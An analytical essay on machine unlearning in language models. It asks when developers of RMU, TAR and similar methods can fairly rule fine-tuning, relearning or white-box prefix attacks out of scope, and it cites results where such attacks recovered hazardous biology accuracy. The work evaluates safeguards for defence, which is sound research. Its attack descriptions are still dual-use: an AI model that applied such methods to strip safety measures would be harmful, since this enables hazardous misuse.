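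A developer who gives up the claim of erasure also loses a reason to prefer unlearning to other safeguards. Li and colleagues preferred unlearning to refusal training because a jailbreak is no use against a model that lacks the knowledge. A developer who now says only that ordinary users can't reach the knowledge is offering the same kind of protection as refusal training or a filter. Łucki and colleagues left a method called ECO out of their tests, although it outperformed the others, because it filters prompts before the model processes them and leaves the weights unchanged, which they reasonably decided was not unlearning. But a developer who promises only to stop API users has to explain why unlearning is better than ECO.

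### What a fair threat model needs

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defences against small changes to images. Nearly all assumed an attacker who starts from a random picture and may alter it only slightly. The team could not find a real system in which an attacker would have to keep a change undetectable.

One common justification was that somebody might put subtle marks on a stop sign to make a self-driving car miss it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. They conclude that a threat model should describe at least one real system and an attacker with a plausible reason to attack it, and should explain why that attacker would not take an easier route. When a model's weights are public, fine-tuning is often easier than searching for a prompt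 that works, so a threat model that covers only prompts omits an easier attack, just as one that covers only subtle marks on stop signs does.

They also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who moves second can study the attack and respond to it, as a provider can by running RMU after each customer's fine-tuning. A developer who publishes the weights has to move first and can't respond later, so the defence has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

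Limits on an attacker's access are easier to justify than limits on what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by using the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to a network's output, because an attacker can find it by subtraction. RMU pushes activations towards a fixed random vector inside the network, and Arditi and Chughtai removed much of its effect by a similar subtraction. A developer who keeps the weights private can fairly exclude attacks that require them from the threat model, but can't fairly exclude attackers who know that the developer used RMU.

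A threat model can also overstate what an attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban a user the first time they upload a forbidden picture, so it may be realistic to assume an attacker gets only a few tries. An AI company could make the same argument about prompts if it actually watches for abuse and closes abusers' accounts.

### Six questions about the scope

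These considerations lead to six questions that a reader can put to any developer who dismisses an attack as out of scope.

1. Did the developer state the scope before the attack appeared? Limits that a developer adds afterwards may be accurate, and future users need them, but they can't rescue the original claim, because the developer could have drawn them to exclude that attack.

2. Does the wording of the claim stay within the scope? Many people read only a title or an abstract. Li and colleagues write that a main purpose of unlearning is to make knowledge "irrecoverable, even when subject to optimization pressure", and exclude fine-tuning later in the same section. Fine-tuning is a form of optimisation, so a reader could easily think that the promise covers it.

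3. Does the release match the scope? A developer who publishes the weights gives everyone the access that a closed-model scope leaves out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore recommend assessing an open model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. Private weights are not always enough. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 US cents, compromised a closed model's safety training through OpenAI's API. The experiment did not involve unlearning, but a relearning attack could use the same access.

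4. Does another safeguard meet the excluded attacker? It is reasonable to leave an attacker out of one method's scope if something else deals with them. Gilmer and colleagues mention phones that check the depth and heat of a face as well as its picture, so that the image classifier does not have to stop every impostor alone. An API provider can check customers' identities and screen the data they upload. Few such options remain after an open release. Tse and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can easily switch off a separate filter, although it may still prevent some accidental misuse.

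5. Do attacks inside the scope fail? Carlini and colleagues insist on testing with attackers who know the defence and adapt to it, because researchers tuned the existing attacks against older defences. Random testing is even weaker. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tries have a chance of only 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.1%, of finding a failure. An attacker who knows where to look may need just one.

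6. Does the scope shrink after each break? Correcting a claim once is normal in research. If a developer narrows it every time an attack succeeds, no experiment can ever count against it, and the claim is no longer falsifiable.

Some of the answers matter more than others. A developer can correct careless wording. But if the release gives attackers the excluded access and nothing else stops them, the reply fails no matter how early and clearly the developer stated the scope. It also fails if the attack was within that scope.

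### What an excluded attack can still reveal

Even when the reply is fair, the attack may have exposed a weakness that matters within the threat model. If fine-tuning shows that the knowledge is still in the weights, an untried prompt might also elicit it.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks that change only a model's input with attacks that tamper with the model itself, to test how well one kind predicts the other. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. Adding a released TAR model gave them 65 models, and they attacked each one in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the input, including GCG, a prompt written by a person, and a method in which a second language model keeps improving the prompt.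 The other six disturbed the model's activations, pruned its weights or fine-tuned it.

Each attack had to work on any question. This mattered because an attacker who tailors an input to one question can sometimes force a particular answer, whether or not the model knows it. Here are some of the results, taking the best version from each training run, with accuracy on WMDP biology in per cent:

| Model | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
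|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting is the main circuit-breaking method. To compare the methods, Che and colleagues gave each model an unlearning score:

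$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{fall in WMDP accuracy}) - (\text{fall in general ability})}{(\text{original WMDP accuracy}) - (\text{accuracy from guessing})}.$$

General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with MT-Bench counting for half. A score of 1 means that unlearning reduced the model to guessing on the hazardous questions without lowering its general ability. Representation rerouting scored 0.96. TAR scored only 0.09, because the model's loss of general ability almost cancelled its drop on WMDP.

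On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied its own attack, which the paper's authors from outside the institute did not know. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. So a fine-tuning test usually, but not always, gives an upper limit on what prompts will recover.

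The limit is also very loose. Tampering raised the accuracy of the representation rerouting model by 40 percentage points, while the best input attack raised it by two. Tampering raised the RMU model's accuracy less than that, but input attacks raised it more. A developer therefore can't use fine-tuning results alone to decide which of these models would be safest behind an API.

Some forms of tampering were more informative. Pruning, disturbing the activations and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text tended to work best on the same models as the input attacks. For the UK institute's attack, the relationship was weaker but still held for pruning and Wikipedia text. The team also tried to predict each model's worst result under input attacks from its results under four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when the predictors were all input attacks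 and 0.83 when they could also include tampering, a useful but modest improvement.

This evidence is limited because all 65 models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 64 of them were snapshots from just eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their significance figures only as a rough guide. They repeated the study on nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than the input attacks, but they found no reliable correlation between the success of the two kinds of attack.

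The five input attacks may also have been too weak. The best of them raised RMU to 34%, while the improved prefixes that Łucki and colleagues computed raised a different RMU model to 53.9%, close to the 57% that tampering reached in this study. Comparing different base models is risky, but we would expect this pattern if the tampering result indicated how much knowledge could be recovered with a better prompt.

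If a developer promises only that prompts will not recover the unlearned knowledge, a successful fine-tuning attack does not prove the promise false. The developer should still treat the attack as a reason to search harder for prompts that recover it, particularly when fine-tuning on harmless text was enough.

### The argument from effort

Developers can also argue that an attack takes so much skill, time or data that few people would bother. To judge this, compare the attack with the attacker's other options. Suppose that attacking the unlearned model costs *A*, teaching the subject to a model that never knew it costs *T*, and getting the same help elsewhere costs *E*. The attacker will choose the cheapest, so after unlearning the knowledge costs

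$$\min(A,\,T,\,E).$$

The statement that enough training teaches any model anything is about *T*, so it excuses a successful attack only if *A* is close to *T*. If *A* is much lower, the attacker has probably saved effort by using knowledge that was still in the model. In the comparison from *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured in tokens of unwanted text, *A* was about 14% of *T* for the RMU model.

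Che and colleagues found attacks that needed even less fine-tuning. None of their runs used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised biology accuracy by more than 25 points. They could not measure *T* because they had no model that had never learned the biology, but a model is unlikely to learn that much of a subject in one step.

An increase in *A* matters only if it deters someone from attacking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) makes this point about image classifiers, arguing that a defence that an attack breaks in ten seconds is no more robust than one that the same attack breaks in one second. Likewise, an unlearning method is no more robust if a fine-tuning attack on it takes an hour instead of a minute.

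#### Finding the material elsewhere

If *E* is very low, neither the unlearning nor the attack makes much difference. Li and colleagues say that some of the biology in WMDP is mainly knowledge that people with little skill can easily find online. Removing that knowledge from a model does little to protect an attacker's victims, although a chatbot that explains the material and answers follow-up questions may still help an attacker more than a web page would.

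An attacker may also be able to get the missing knowledge from another model. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If nobody removes hazardous knowledge from open models, keeping it out of a closed one may delay an attacker by only a few months. But neither figure measures hazardous biology, and an open model trained on filtered data could lack that knowledge even if it caught up in other areas.

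Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, which they call marginal risk, but say most evaluations still don't make it systematically. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If each developer argues that the knowledge is already available from other models, none has a reason to remove it.

#### Who has to pay

The argument from effort also depends on whether every attacker has to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues describe four groups who might misuse an open model, ranging from ordinary users who never change the weights to groups with resources like those of an AI company. A skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. If the removal costs $1,000 and 500 people use the altered model, the cost is $2 per person.

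Li and colleagues describe the same pattern in hacking. An expert can take years to find a weakness in an important system, but once somebody packages the method as a tool, people with far less skill can use it. The need for expertise is therefore a real obstacle to attacking a model behind an API, where the altered copy stays on the provider's computers, but a much smaller one once the weights are public.

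### Three verdicts

The table applies the six questions to RMU behind an API, the same kind of unlearning in an open-weight model, and the original claim that TAR resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

| Question | RMU behind an API | RMU-style unlearning, open weights | Resistance to 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope stated before the attack? | Yes | Yes for RMU, but for closed models | Yes |
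| Wording within the scope? | Only partly | No, if it promises removal | Yes, but it leaves out data and settings |
| Release matches the scope? | Yes, if the provider unlearns last | No | Yes |
| Another safeguard for excluded attackers? | Identity checks and monitoring | Very little after download | Very little after download |
| Attacks inside the scope fail? | Mostly, for hand-written prompts on WMDP | Doubtful for compressed copies | No |
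| Scope shrinks after a break? | No | Not if the developer keeps the original limits | Yes, once |

#### RMU behind an API

A provider who keeps the weights private and runs RMU after all fine-tuning can fairly say that relearning attacks are out of scope. This limit on scope dates from the original paper and follows from how the provider uses the method. People who write prompts by hand have also recovered little hazardous biology knowledge from RMU models.

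The verdict no longer holds if customers can fine-tune the model after unlearning. The reply also doesn't support the claim that RMU removed the knowledge. A provider would do better to say that RMU makes hazardous knowledge hard to reach through prompts, and to test that claim with the strongest prompts it can find.

#### RMU-style unlearning in an open-weight model

The reply is an evasion when a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it. The RMU paper excludes that attacker because it assumes a provider who can apply unlearning later. A developer who has published the weights has no such chance, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

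The developer could still claim that the model gives less help with hazardous tasks to people who use it exactly as downloaded, but that claim doesn't cover people who compress or fine-tune it for innocent reasons. Tse and colleagues consider testing with hostile fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release.

They also suggest releasing a model in stages. Their example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, which helped write the framework. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then offered broader access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives a developer time to discover that unlearning has failed, but it does not make the unlearning harder to reverse once the weights are out.

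#### Resistance to a stated number of steps

TAR's developers could fairly exclude attackers who train for longer than 5,000 steps, but outside researchers' attacks succeeded within 1,000 steps. Some of these attacks used different learning rates or trained small adapters, and a developer might object that the original tests had not covered those settings. But attackers choose their own settings, so a claim that specifies only a number of steps has to hold for any reasonable choice. The attacks were within the claim's scope and showed that it was false.

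One correction of this kind is not a sign of bad faith, but the later claim of resistance to "hundreds of steps" needs its own test. If that claim holds up, a reader should still ask whether the limit excludes any attackers who matter, since even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

Such a defence also has to justify the harm it does to ordinary users. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which one defence was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. If a defence loses *a* points in ordinary use and gains *b* points under attack, it breaks even when the share of attacks is

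$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

TAR scored about 11 points lower than RMU on unrelated subjects and about 30 points lower on hazardous ones after its developers' own attacks. If a wrong answer to a student matters as much as a right answer to somebody making a weapon, TAR breaks even when about 27% (11/41) of users are attackers. The wrong answer surely matters much less, so TAR could be worthwhile with far fewer attackers, but only if its protection held, and it largely did not under the outside attacks.

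### Holding critics to the same standard

Critics, too, should say what access they used and limit their conclusions to attackers with that access. Łucki and colleagues clearly state that they had white-box access, while RMU assumes only black-box access, and that they also assumed access to the original model or an equivalent. They justify this greater access by arguing that white-box tests show whether knowledge is still in the weights and that open-weight models are becoming more powerful.

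Their main conclusion, that RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it, holds despite the difference in access because it is about the weights. Their best evidence comes from attacks that could not have taught the model the answers.

They also propose that unlearning for safety has failed if at least one method recovers substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by fine-tuning on data that has little to do with the removed knowledge. RMU clearly fails this test. A developer who promised erasure has to accept that result, but one who promised only to stop API users from getting the knowledge never agreed to such a strict standard.

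Prefixes computed from a model's weights and six WMDP questions are a harder case. Placed before other questions, they brought back much of the accuracy that RMU had removed. Finding such a prefix takes white-box access, but anyone can type it. The result shows that such prompts exist, and anyone with the skill can look for them if the weights are public. It doesn't show that an API user could find one for a model with private weights. That user would need a search method that uses only the API, or a prefix computed on another model that also works on this one.

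It is also unclear how much the prefixes would help. Łucki and colleagues report that the prefixes that raised accuracy most did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. Others restored it, but the model's answers were often wrong and too confident.

Their broader conclusion, that existing unlearning is no different from safety training, goes further than their evidence. Similar attacks defeated both when the attacker had white-box access. But they did not test whether RMU is harder than refusal training for ordinary users to get past with prompts alone, which is the comparison that matters most to a company choosing a safeguard for its API.

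They also argue that black-box tests are insufficient for judging unlearning. They are right if the developer claims to have erased the knowledge. But if the developer promises only to stop people who type prompts, strong black-box tests directly measure whether that promise holds, and white-box attacks help mainly by showing where to look for better prompts.
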